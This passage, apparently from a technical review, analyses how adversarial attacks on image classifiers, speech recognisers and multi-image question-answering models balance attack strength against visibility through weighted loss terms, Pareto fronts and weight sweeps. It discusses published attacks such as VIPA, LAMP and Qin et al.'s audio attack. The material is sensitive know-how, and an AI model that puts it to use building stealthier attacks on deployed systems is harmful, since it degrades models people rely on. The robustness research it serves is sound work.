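Many recent attacks add more terms. *IAP* (2025), which hides a perturbation in a small patch of an image, uses one cross-entropy term for the target class, another for the true class, and a distance that reflects how sensitive human vision is at each location. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) adds an imperceptibility loss and an acoustic feature loss, each with its own weight, to its attack loss. Binary search doesn't extend to such losses, because when an attack with two weights fails, the failure doesn't indicate which weight to change.

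One remedy is to normalise the gradients, dividing each by its own length before adding them. If the attack term's gradient has length 0.01 and the visibility term's has length 5, then with equal weights the visibility term contributes 500 times as much to the sum. After normalising, the two contribute equally, and a weight of 2 doubles a term's contribution whatever its units. However, normalising discards the information in the gradients' lengths. A term's gradient normally shrinks when its goal is almost met, but the normalised gradient stays the same length, so the search tends to jitter around the minimum. A clipped margin that has reached zero has a zero gradient, so the code must avoid dividing by zero.

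Some forms of gradient normalisation don't change the balance between loss terms. Dividing the gradient of a finished sum by a single number scales every term equally, so a ratio of 500 to 1 between them stays the same. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) divides the gradient of the total loss by its L1 norm, and *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) divides its gradient by the mean absolute value. Both then add the result to a running total of earlier gradients, so the division keeps one step with a huge gradient from dominating the others.

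*VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) normalises each term separately and gives each its own step size. The attack projects a light pattern onto a real object so that classifiers mislabel it from many camera angles. The algorithm never adds the attack loss and the distance, although the paper states the objective as their sum. In each of 30 iterations, it simulates 18 camera views. The pattern takes an attack step of length 3 if the lowest confidence in the attack, over all classifiers and views, is still under a threshold, or if the average change in the image is still under a limit. Otherwise, it takes a stealth step of length 1. The algorithm returns the least visible pattern that fooled the classifiers.

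This replaces the weight between attack and stealth with two thresholds and a ratio of step lengths. The stealth loss is still a weighted sum of three distances, and each classifier still has a weight in the attack loss. The paper's main text gives the step lengths but not the values of those weights.

The limit on visibility gave little control over how visible VIPA's untargeted attacks were. When Han and colleagues raised it from 4 to 5 to 6, the attacks' PSNR stayed between 39.93 and 39.97 dB. The same change lowered the PSNR of SPAA, an earlier projector attack, from 39.7 to 37.5 dB. The likely reason is that VIPA returns the least visible successful attack it finds, which may be well below all three limits. VIPA's success rate rose from 71% to 77%, but each figure comes from 300 trials in only five scenes, so the rise could be chance.

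VIPA beat the earlier methods, with an average untargeted success rate of 75%, against 58% for SPAA, the next best, and a higher PSNR than SPAA at all three limits. It is unclear how much the separate steps contributed, since VIPA also optimises over many views. In a further test on three other scenes, increasing the number of views from one to 18 raised the success rate from 51% to 91% and lowered the PSNR from about 41.4 to 39.7.

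### Weights that adapt during the run

A weight can also change while the attack runs. An early case comes from speech recognition. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, altered recordings so that Lingvo, a speech recogniser, transcribed them as a sentence of the attackers' choice. They relied on masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Their loss is

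$$\ell_{\text{net}}(x+\delta,\, y) + \alpha\, \ell_{\theta}(x, \delta)$$

where ℓ_net is the cross-entropy of the target sentence *y*, and ℓ_θ is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the level that the recording masks.

Minimising this from scratch was difficult because the search had to push a large perturbation below the masking level and fool the network at the same time. Qin and colleagues therefore used two stages. The first used the attack loss alone, with a shrinking limit on the perturbation's size. The second removed the limit and added the masking term, with α starting at about 0.05. Every 20 iterations they raised α if the recogniser output the target sentence, and every 50 they lowered it if it didn't. The longer interval gave the search time to recover after a rise.

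The rule covers a wide range of weights in one run. If each increase were 20%, for instance, 50 successful checks over 1,000 iterations would raise α from 0.05 to about 455. The rule also gives each recording its own weight, which helps when recordings differ a lot, because a noisy recording can mask a larger perturbation than a quiet one.

All 1,000 attacks succeeded. In a listening test, people reported noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of the recordings altered by an earlier Carlini and Wagner attack, which limits only the loudest change. Listeners who heard the original and the new attack side by side still picked out the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

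An adaptive weight finds a workable balance for each input, but it can't remove a conflict between the goals. The trade-off returned when Qin and colleagues also wanted the recordings to work after simulated room echoes. Without the masking term, 63% of the attacks worked after the echoes, and listeners heard noise in all of the altered recordings. With the masking term and an adaptive α, 50% worked, and listeners heard noise in 83% of the altered recordings, compared with 6% of the originals.

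Later audio attacks kept the rule but modified it. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) starts with an α low enough for the attack to succeed on any recording, keeps that value as the minimum, and multiplies the masking loss by a factor that depends on the recording's length. Without such a factor, the same α could have different effects on short and long clips. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) logs α and treats a high value as a sign of a strong adversarial example. This is reasonable within one experiment, since a high α means that the attack kept succeeding as inaudibility was given more weight. Comparing α across experiments is risky, because it also depends on the units of both losses, the size of each increase and the number of iterations.

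An adaptive attack changes the weight as it runs, so there is no single value to report. To repeat the attack, a reader needs the starting weight, the size of the changes, the intervals between checks, and which of the successful versions the attacker kept.

### What a sweep costs

The simplest method is a sweep, which runs the attack at many weight settings and compares the outcomes. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can stay at 1. If each of the others takes five values, a full grid has 5 settings for two loss terms, 25 for three and 3,125 for six.

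Whether that is practical depends on the attack. VIPA takes 30 to 45 minutes per scene on a laptop. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that answer questions about several images at once, using perturbations trained to work on any image. One training run takes 48 GPU-hours.

| Terms | Weights to vary | Settings | One scene, at VIPA's speed | One GPU, at LAMP's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
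| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 to 4 hours | 10 days |
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 13 to 19 hours | 50 days |
| 6 | 5 | 3,125 | 65 to 98 days | 17 years |

LAMP's loss has five terms, so even with the first weight fixed, trying five values for each of the others would take 625 runs, or more than three years on one GPU. Varying the first weight as well adds redundant runs. With three terms and the values 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, for example, a grid of 125 settings contains only 61 different sets of ratios. Running a coarse grid on a few images first saves time, but if those images also appear in the final results, the weights are partly fitted to the test data.

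Many researchers vary one weight at a time and leave the others at their defaults. For six terms this takes 21 runs instead of 3,125, but it can miss the best setting entirely. Here is an invented attack with weights for attack strength, visibility and output quality, scored by the share of photos that meet all three goals:

| Attack | Visibility | Quality | Photos meeting all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
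| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 60% |

In this case the quality weight is too high. Raising only the attack weight makes the changes too visible, and raising only the visibility weight makes too many attacks fail. A researcher who tried only those two changes would keep the default and might report that it was optimal. Raising both weights fourfold gives a better setting and is equivalent to cutting the quality weight to a quarter, so a sweep that also varied the quality weight would have found it. With more terms, the best setting may require changing several ratios at once, in which case varying one weight at a time will not reach it.

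### When the weights seem not to matter

Ishmam and colleagues conclude that the weights on their five losses need little tuning. The attack succeeded on 72.9% of the questions in the Mantis-Eval test with all five weights at 1, and on 73.43% with the last two raised to 1.2.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper compares only two settings, and no weight differs between them by more than 20%. Mantis-Eval has 217 questions, so the difference in results amounts to little more than one question. The paper also gives two success rates for the attack without its fourth term, 70.32% and 61.1%, and doesn't explain the gap. Either the setups differed, or results vary far more between runs than between the two weight settings.

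Still, the result may well be right, because all five terms aim to disrupt the model. One lowers the probability of the correct words. Two push the model's internal states and attention patterns away from normal. The fourth draws attention from the clean images and text towards the perturbed images, and the last weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt. None measures visibility, which a fixed budget of 12 levels controls, so changing the weights only shifts effort between ways of disrupting the model. Ishmam and colleagues also found that the gradients of the last two terms were almost perpendicular to those of the others, with cosine similarities of 0.0032 and 0.0021, so small steps that serve either of these terms do little to help or harm the others. These findings don't suggest that a weight between attack strength and visibility would matter as little.

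A less welcome cause of insensitivity to the weights is that one term dominates the others. LAMP's formulas allow this. The second term is an average of cosine similarities, so it stays between −1 and 1, while the fourth adds up attention over all the clean tokens (the small pieces into which the model divides images and text) and can reach the hundreds in a long prompt. The published weight ratio of 1.2 to 1 is therefore a poor guide to the actual balance. Dominance doesn't seem to fully explain the insensitivity, however, since success fell by three to five points when Ishmam and colleagues removed any one of the first four terms from a version without the fifth.

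The problem can be especially hard to notice in attacks that use only the sign of the gradient. If the attack term pushes a pixel up with a slope of 3 and the visibility term pulls it down with a slope of 0.02, the pixel moves up by the same amount whether the visibility weight is 1 or 100. At 200 it moves down. A sweep from 0.5 to 2 would therefore show stable results even though the visibility term has no effect. To check whether stable results have this cause, a tester can log the size of each term's weighted gradient during the run and vary each weight by factors of ten until the results for at least one goal change.

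## Trade-offs that no choice of weights can reach

Even a fine sweep over the weights can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose we add a sixth attack, F, to the five invented ones from the first section. F succeeds on 65% of photos and is noticed by 16% of viewers. None of the others dominates it. B succeeds on 80% of photos but is noticed by 20% of viewers, while D is noticed by only 8% but succeeds on 50% of photos. If the score is *w* times the failure rate plus the visibility, and lower is better, F scores 35*w* + 16. That is lower than B's 20*w* + 20 only if *w* is below 0.27, and lower than D's 50*w* + 8 only if *w* is above 0.53. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the sweep never selects F.

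F is unsupported, meaning that it is on the Pareto front but does not minimise any weighted sum. A, B and D are supported. Someone who can tolerate a visibility of 16% but not 20% would want F, but a sweep over the weights would return D.

### Where the line touches

A plot with failure rate on the horizontal axis and visibility on the vertical axis shows why no weight selects F. Good attacks lie towards the lower left. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. Minimising the sum means sliding this line as far towards the lower left as possible while it still touches an achievable outcome. At F's failure rate, the line through B and D is at 14% visibility, while F is at 16%. A line through F can therefore always slide further down to B or D, whatever its slope.

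A front that bulges towards the lower left everywhere is convex, and a sliding line can come to rest at any point on it. If the front has a dent, the line rests on the two rims and cannot reach the points inside, which are called unsupported. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025), a set of lecture notes, shows the extreme case of a two-goal front that bulges towards the upper right along its whole length, where a weighted sum finds only the two ends.

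The limitation applies to any loss with a weighted penalty. Wei and Niethammer (2021) point it out in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* for classifiers trained to minimise their error plus a multiple of their unfairness. An attack loss plus a multiple of the perturbation's visibility has the same form.

A minimiser of a sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, whatever the shape of the front. If another outcome dominated it, that outcome would be no worse in any term and better in at least one, so its sum would be lower, which is impossible because the minimiser already has the lowest sum. If a weight is zero, the minimiser may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose another attack succeeded 95% of the time, like A, but 60% of viewers noticed it. With no weight on visibility, the two would tie, and the search might return the more visible one.

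The converse, that every Pareto-optimal point minimises some weighted sum, holds only under certain conditions. Emmerich and Deutz state that on a convex front, positive weights exist for every point at which the exchange rate between the goals is bounded, meaning that a small gain on one goal never requires an unlimited loss on another. Tran, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions*, instead assume that all the losses are convex functions on a convex set of inputs. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The losses of a neural network are generally not convex functions of the pixels, so this theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker can reach the whole front by changing the weights. The front can still be convex even when the losses are not.

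These theorems also assume that the weighted sum has a minimum. Emmerich and Deutz give an example without one, in which the goals are to make a rectangle's area large and its perimeter small. Squares are the Pareto-optimal shapes, since no other rectangle with the same perimeter has as much area. With weights of 0.5 on minus the area and 0.5 on the perimeter, the slopes of the sum are zero only at the square with sides of 2. This is a saddle point, from which the sum falls in some directions and rises in others. That square has the highest sum of any square, and the sum falls without limit as the squares get bigger.

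### One classifier and six losses

A very small attack problem shows where such gaps come from. Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and recognises a photo correctly with a logit margin of 4. Moving the photo a distance *r* in the most effective direction lowers the margin to 4 − 2*r*. The boundary is therefore at *r* = 2, and 2 is the size of the smallest successful perturbation if a tie counts as a success. The probability of the correct class is

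$$p(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2r-4}}$$

which is 98.2% at the start and 50% at the boundary. The attacker minimises a distance term plus *c* times an attack loss. The table gives the lowest *c* at which the true minimum of the sum is a successful attack. It then gives the lowest *c* at which gradient descent succeeds when it starts from the unaltered photo and takes small steps.

| Distance term | Attack loss | True minimum succeeds from | At distance | Gradient descent succeeds from | At distance |
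|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | *p* | *c* = 3.44 | 2.77 | *c* = 28.3 | 4.0 |
| *r* | max(4 − 2*r*, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| *r*, at most 10 | ln *p* | 0.63 | 10 | 27.8 | 10 |
| *r* | −ln(1 − *p*) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *r*² | max(4 − 2*r*, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *r*² | *p* | 8.35 | 2.08 | 11.1 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the minimum stays at the unaltered photo until *c* reaches about 3.44, then jumps to a distance of 2.77. Plotted against distance, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that hardly falls at first, falls fastest at the boundary and then levels off. A straight line drawn under the curve from its starting point touches it again only at 2.77, so every distance in between, including the boundary, is unsupported. The smallest successful perturbation that can minimize this loss is therefore almost 40% larger than necessary.

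Gradient descent does worse because it uses only the local slope. At the unaltered photo, *p* falls by only 0.035 per unit of distance, so the sum starts to fall only if *c* exceeds 1/0.035, or about 28.3. With a weight that large, the search continues past the boundary until the slope has shrunk back to 0.035. The curve is symmetric about the boundary, so this happens at a distance of 4, twice as far as necessary.

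The result depends heavily on where gradient descent starts. If it starts from a photo well past the boundary with *c* = 2.1, it stops at a distance of about 2.22, which is not the true minimum for any *c*. Lowering *c* gradually towards 2, with each run starting from the last result, brings the photo almost to the boundary. Below 2, the photo returns to the original. A local search can therefore reach some unsupported points, but only from one side.

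The third row uses minus the cross-entropy of the correct class. This term falls faster and faster as the photo moves away from the original, so the sum is lowest either at the unaltered photo or at the limit. The weight therefore determines only whether the photo is altered, and the limit determines by how much. Without a limit, the sum has no minimum for any *c* above 0.5, just as the rectangle's sum has none.

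With two classes, lowering the correct class's probability and raising the other's are the same task, yet the cross-entropy of the other class, in the fourth row, behaves quite differently. It is convex in *r*, and for *c* above about 0.51 the minimum is at

$$r = 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2c - 1)$$

Every distance minimizes the weighted loss for some weight, and with *c* = 1 the minimum lies exactly on the boundary. This may partly explain why the targeted cross-entropy attack always succeeded in Carlini and Wagner's comparison.

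In the second row, the clipped margin falls linearly with distance up to the boundary. The best distance is 0 when *c* is below 0.5 and 2 when *c* is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all distances from 0 to 2 tie, so they are all supported, but a sweep over *c* will almost never return any distance except 0 or 2.

### When some constant gives the smallest perturbation

An attacker who only wants the smallest successful perturbation doesn't need the rest of the front. Carlini and Wagner state this goal as minimising the distance subject to *f* ≤ 0, which holds exactly when the attack succeeds. They say their weighted sum is equivalent to this constrained problem, in that some *c* > 0 gives both the same optimal solution.

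The second row of the table is consistent with their claim, but the first row is a counterexample. The loss *p* − 0.5 meets their condition on *f*, and the sum has its minimum at the same point as with *p*, because subtracting a constant doesn't move it. No *c* puts that minimum at the boundary. The sum is lower at the boundary than at the unaltered photo only if *c* is at least 4.15, because the move adds 2 units of distance and lowers *p* by 0.482. It is lower at the boundary than at points slightly beyond only if *c* is at most 2, because each further unit of distance there lowers *p* by about 0.5.

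Clipping removes the second requirement. The term max(*p* − 0.5, 0) stops decreasing at the boundary, and any *c* from 4.15 upwards puts the minimum at exactly 2. In optimisation theory, such a term is called an exact penalty because a finite weight can give the weighted sum the same solution as the constrained problem.

To see when this works in general, let *D*\* be the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds. Every perturbation with a smaller distance *D* fails, so its attack loss *f* is positive. The successful one has the lowest sum if, for all of these failures,

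$$c \ge \frac{D^* - D}{f}$$

If the ratio on the right has an upper bound, any *c* above that bound works. For the clipped margin in the example, the ratio is (2 − *r*)/(4 − 2*r*), which is 0.5 everywhere. Squaring the clipped margin removes the bound, because the squared loss becomes so flat near the boundary that the ratio grows without limit. The minimum is then at *r* = 2 − 1/(8*c*), so even with *c* = 100 the attack stops 0.00125 short of the boundary and the label stays correct.

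On a real network, the bound can be finite but very large. Suppose that a perturbation at distance 1 brings the clipped margin down to 0.01 without changing the label, and the nearest perturbation that does change it is at distance 2. Then *c* must be at least (2 − 1)/0.01 = 100. Such near misses vary between photos, which is a good reason to search for *c* separately for each photo, as Carlini and Wagner do.

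Gradient descent may fail to find the minimum even when a suitable *c* exists. The clipped probability has the same flat start as the unclipped one, so in the example the search doesn't move until *c* exceeds 28.3, although 4.15 would be enough for the true minimum. Two of the three probability-based losses that often failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests were clipped, so those two probably failed because of the search and not because they lacked equivalence.

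### Rescaled goals and uneven results

Whether a point is supported depends on the formula for each goal. Replacing the distance *r* with *r*² doesn't change which of two perturbations is smaller, so the same perturbations remain Pareto-optimal, but it changes the shape of the front. With the clipped margin and the squared distance, the minimum is at *r* = *c* until *c* reaches 2, where the boundary is, and stays at *r* = 2 for larger weights. A sweep over *c* can therefore return any point on the front, whereas with the unsquared distance it returned only the two ends. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack also uses the squared distance.

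Squaring doesn't remove the gap for every attack loss. With *p* as the attack loss, the minimum still jumps from about 0.23 to 2.08, so no weight puts it exactly on the boundary, though some come close. A gap in a paper's trade-off curve may come from its choice of loss terms, in which case another formula for the same goals would remove it.

The squared distance also shows why the theorem for convex fronts needs a bounded exchange rate. Very small changes to the photo add almost nothing to the squared distance, so any positive *c* moves the minimum away from the original. The unaltered photo is Pareto-optimal, but it is the minimum only when *c* = 0. Tran and colleagues state the theorem for convex losses slightly too strongly, because they claim that positive weights exist for every Pareto-optimal point, without this exception.

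A fully supported front can still be hard to cover. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain why evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced points even when the front is convex. The weight corresponds to the slope of the front, and the slope may change slowly along one stretch and quickly along another. The fourth loss in the example, −ln(1 − *p*), needs these weights for evenly spaced distances:

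| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0.51 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 4.19 | 27.8 |

Setting *c* to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would give distances from 2 to 3.1. A sweep by factors of ten from 0.01 to 100 would give 0, 0, 2, 3.47 and 4.65, again with nothing between the original and the boundary. Wei and Niethammer warn of similar clumping with another way of combining losses, and they space their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Logarithmic spacing is a sensible first pass, but the table shows that the interesting weights can all lie within a factor of two.

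When a sweep leaves a gap, testing one more weight can show whether finer steps would fill it. The weight to test is the one at which the outcomes on either side of the gap have equal weighted sums. For B and D this is *w* = 0.4, where both score 28. If the minimum at that weight is lower than the tied score, it is a new supported point inside the gap. If nothing scores lower, everything between the two outcomes is either unsupported or exactly on the line that joins them, and finer steps are not worth running. F, for example, is unsupported because it scores 30. The test is less conclusive with a neural network because gradient descent may have missed the minimum, so it is worth repeating from several starting points.

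### The dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network to do several tasks, disagree about how much these gaps matter in practice. Each task has its own loss, and the default is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses. Researchers have proposed many specialised optimisers that compute each task's gradient separately and combine the gradients in other ways.

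Two studies found little benefit in complex multi-task optimisers. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) added the losses with equal weights and used standard stabilisation and regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). In popular tests of supervised and reinforcement learning, this sum matched or beat the complex optimisers, most of which also need considerably more memory and time. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found no improvement over what ordinary optimisation of a weighted average can achieve.

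*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) examines whether weighted sums can reach every point of the front. It studies linear networks that compress the input into *q* shared numbers, from which each of *k* tasks computes its own prediction. If *q* is at least *k*, all tasks can reach their best loss at once, so the front is a single point that any weights will reach. If *q* is less than *k*, lowering one task's loss can raise another's.

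For *q* = 1 and *q* = *k* − 1, Hu and colleagues proved that the achievable outcomes form a union of 2^(*k*−1) curved surfaces. A balanced compromise may lie in a valley where several surfaces meet. For any choice of weights, moving from that point along one of the surfaces improves the weighted sum at the expense of some task, so no weights produce the compromise.

They also showed that, for *q* = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if no two tasks' best predictions are negatively correlated, possibly after flipping the signs of some. Under some technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. Two tasks always satisfy it, because flipping one sign is enough, but it quickly becomes very unlikely to hold as tasks are added, at least if the predictions point in random directions.

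To test the theory, Hu and colleagues trained a linear network with a single shared number to predict the torques of three robot arms. They tried 100,000 random sets of loss weights. The solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. Two specialised optimisers each found a balanced solution in the middle. This is convincing evidence that some trade-offs can't be reached by any choice of weights, but the network tested has about as little shared capacity as a network can have. Each optimiser also returned only one solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a user could choose among the balanced ones.

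The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Hu and colleagues say that they don't aim to refute the findings of Xin and colleagues, and they ask for a theory that explains why weighted sums work so well on modern networks. One plausible explanation is that a large network may have enough capacity for all its tasks, which leaves little conflict between them. An unreachable trade-off also doesn't matter if nobody wants it, or if the specialised optimisers don't reach it either.

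To remedy this, Hu and colleagues also propose choosing at random between two trained networks each time. The expected losses are then averages of the two networks' losses, so every point on the straight line between them is achievable. This fills in the dents in the front, and weighted sums can reach every point of the new front.

However, the old unsupported points are no longer on that front. Using B on half the photos and D on the other half gives a 65% success rate and an average visibility of 14%. This mixture dominates F, so someone who cares only about averages no longer has a reason to choose F.

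### What carries over to attacks

Mixing can mislead when it averages losses instead of the goals themselves. In the classifier example, suppose an attacker moves 72% of a set of identical photos by 2.77 and leaves the rest alone. The average distance is 2, and the average probability of the correct class is 40%. Moving every photo by 2, to the boundary, gives an average probability of 50%, so the mixture looks better. But the mixture fools the classifier on only 72% of the photos, while moving them all to the boundary fools it on every one. Mixing also doesn't help the woman with a single portrait to protect, since she can't post an average of a protected and an unprotected photo.

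Spare capacity doesn't make every trade-off reachable by a weighted sum in an attack either. The model is fixed, and some conflict between strength and imperceptibility always remains because the unaltered input is perfectly imperceptible but normally doesn't fool the model. Gaps in the reachable trade-offs can occur even when an attack has only two goals, as it often does. In Hu and colleagues' setting with *q* = 1, a gap needs at least three tasks, but in an attack the flat start of the probability curve produces one with two goals and a linear classifier.

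Kurin and colleagues suggest that many specialised optimisers work partly as regularisation, which matters when a network must perform well on new data. An attack on one photo and one known model does not need to generalise, so a method of combining gradients would have to help in some other way. Regularisation could well matter for perturbations meant to work on many photos or on unknown models.

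Using one weight for many photos creates a further problem that the theorems don't cover. Suppose that at distance *r*, one photo has a clipped margin of max(0, 4 − 2*r*) and another has one of max(0, 1 − *r*). Their boundaries are at distances 2 and 1. With *c* = 0.7, minimizing the weighted sum moves the first photo to its boundary and leaves the second unaltered, because only the first margin falls steeply enough to outweigh the added distance. The success rate is 50% and the average distance is 1. Attacking only the second photo would give the same success rate with an average distance of 0.5. The weighted sum's solution is therefore dominated on success rate and distance, the measures that a results table would report, even though it is Pareto-optimal for the average losses in the formula.

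The work of Xin and colleagues and of Kurin and colleagues suggests that attack papers should compare a new way of combining losses with a weighted sum that received just as much tuning and uses the same attack loss and distance measure. If a paper claims to reach trade-offs that weights can't, its outcomes should lie in a gap that remains in the tuned sweep of weights. When average results are what matter, a random mixture of the outcomes on either side of the gap also shouldn't dominate them.

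## What goes wrong when a loss term is dropped

Dropping a term from a weighted sum sets its weight to zero, and the minimiser is then guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal, rather than Pareto-optimal. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states this standard theorem. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) defines an outcome as weakly Pareto-optimal if no achievable outcome is better on every goal at once. An attack that reaches the lowest possible attack loss always meets this condition, even if it produces a picture of pure noise, because no other outcome can have a lower attack loss.

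The search result depends on how many minima the remaining loss has. If there is exactly one, it is still Pareto-optimal, because any outcome that dominated it would have an equal or lower loss, which is impossible when the minimum is unique. With two goals, this minimum lies at an end of the Pareto front, where the remaining goal is as good as possible and the dropped one is usually poor. If several outcomes tie for the minimum, the loss does not distinguish between them, so the result depends on the starting point and step size. If the loss has no minimum, the search continues until it hits a limit or runs out of steps.

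### One end, many ties or no minimum

The linear classifier from the previous section shows all three cases. Its logit margin is 4 − 2*r* at distance *r* from the original photo, so the boundary is at *r* = 2. If the loss contains only the distance, the single minimum is the unaltered photo, which is Pareto-optimal but useless as an attack.

If the loss contains only the clipped margin, every distance from 2 upwards ties at zero. The other two losses in the table have no minimum at any finite distance. The cross-entropy of the wrong class, −ln(1 − *p*), keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, and ln *p* falls without limit. The table shows where gradient descent ends if it starts from the original photo, moves by 0.1 times the slope at each step and can't go beyond a distance of 10:

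| Attack loss, with no distance term | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(4 − 2*r*, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −ln(1 − *p*) | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| ln *p* | 0.6 | 10 | 10 |

The clipped margin gives the ideal answer here, although the loss does not penalise large perturbations, only because the search starts at the original and stops as soon as the slope is zero. If the search started at a distance of 5, where the slope is already zero, it would stay there. The problem with omitting a distance term can therefore go unnoticed until somebody adds a random starting point.

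The result for −ln(1 − *p*) depends on the number of steps, because the slope shrinks as the photo moves away. Each tenfold increase in steps adds a little over 1 to the distance. With ln *p*, 100 steps are too few to fool the classifier, while 1,000 take the photo to the limit.

A very small positive weight can give quite different results from a weight of zero. If the distance term has a thousandth of the weight of the attack loss, the minimum for the clipped margin is at exactly 2, wherever the search starts. The minimum is at 5.8 for −ln(1 − *p*) and still at the limit for ln *p*.

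### Without the attack term

When a loss has no attack term, or one whose weight is too small to matter, the output images are identical to the originals, with infinite PSNR and an SSIM of 1. The measured success rate can still be above zero. If a classifier mislabels 8% of unaltered photos and the tester doesn't exclude them, an untargeted attack that changes nothing has a success rate of 8%. For a targeted attack, the equivalent baseline is the share of images that the model already assigns to the target class.

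An experiment by Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, shows why this baseline matters. They attack encoders, which turn images into lists of features that other models then use. A generator network perturbs each image so that its features match those of a chosen "threat image". A classifier built on the encoder should then give both images the same label. The success rate is the share of altered images that get this label. In datasets with ten equally common classes, about 10% of the images would get it even without the attack.

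Lei and colleagues normally use the L2 distance between features as the attack loss. When they replaced it with InfoNCE, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, the success rate was between 9.5% and 12% in all twelve tests. Unaltered images would have about the same success rate, so this loss evidently failed to steer images towards the target. With cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the feature vectors, the success rate was 0% in four of the twelve tests. That is lower than the rate for unaltered images, so in those tests the perturbations must have changed even the labels of images that belonged to the target class.

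The attack term can also be missing for just part of an input. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimise a simulated car's surface texture so that object detectors fail to recognise the car. Each picture shows the car from one side, so the attack terms have no gradient on the hidden side. A smoothness term still applies to the whole texture. On the hidden side it is effectively the entire loss, and it gradually flattens the pattern that earlier steps produced there. Liu and colleagues therefore block updates to hidden areas. Without the block, the success rate fell by 8.5 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the type of detector.

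### Without the distance term

The best-known images made without reference to an original come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They searched for images that a classifier labels with high confidence, whatever the images look like. Most of their searches used evolutionary algorithms, which change images at random and keep those the classifier labels with the highest confidence. On a classifier for handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits to people but that the classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence.

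The search was harder on AlexNet, which sorts photos into 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations of changing individual pixels, the median confidence was only about 22%, though the images for 45 classes reached 99%. When Nguyen and colleagues instead used small networks that generate regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Removing the need to resemble a photo doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because the search can still fail to find one.

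Different runs produced very different images for the same class, as expected when many unrelated images have almost the same loss. The images often contained just enough features of the class to distinguish it from the others. For example, one "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but was not recognisable as a starfish.

Another test used gradient ascent, which adjusts the pixels to raise the confidence directly. It also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large pixel values, made the images more recognisable and lowered the confidence slightly. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a distance term. They didn't remove one from an existing attack, so they don't measure what such a term contributes.

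Lei and colleagues did run the direct comparison. Their loss is α times the distance between features, plus the L2 distance between the altered image and the original. They raised α from 2 to 5 and then removed the second term, which is equivalent to making α infinite:

| α | Success on CIFAR10 | Success on STL10 | Success on ANIMALS10 | Appearance, as Lei and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
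| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98.25% | good balance of similarity and success |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | noticeable perturbations |
| No similarity term | 100% | 100% | 100% | visually different from the originals |

Removing the term gave no higher success rate than α = 5 and made the images look worse. On these measures, α = 5 dominates the attack without the term, which is therefore only weakly Pareto-optimal. On the first two datasets, α = 2 dominates both α = 5 and the attack without the term.

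The comparison probably understates how much the similarity term can lower the attack's success rate, because nearly every attack already succeeds with the term included. The success rates at α = 2 match those that Lei and colleagues report elsewhere for an encoder called SupCon, on which their attack did best on ANIMALS10. The average over ten encoders on that dataset was 61%, and the lowest rate was 21%. If the initial success rate had been lower, removing the term might have raised it a lot, revealing a real trade-off between success and similarity.

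The evidence on appearance is also thin, with only a few example images and no similarity scores. Lei and colleagues say they clip each perturbation to a limit ε as well, but they don't give the value of ε. The images became visibly different without the similarity term, so the limit must have been too loose to hide the perturbation.

### Without protection for other outputs

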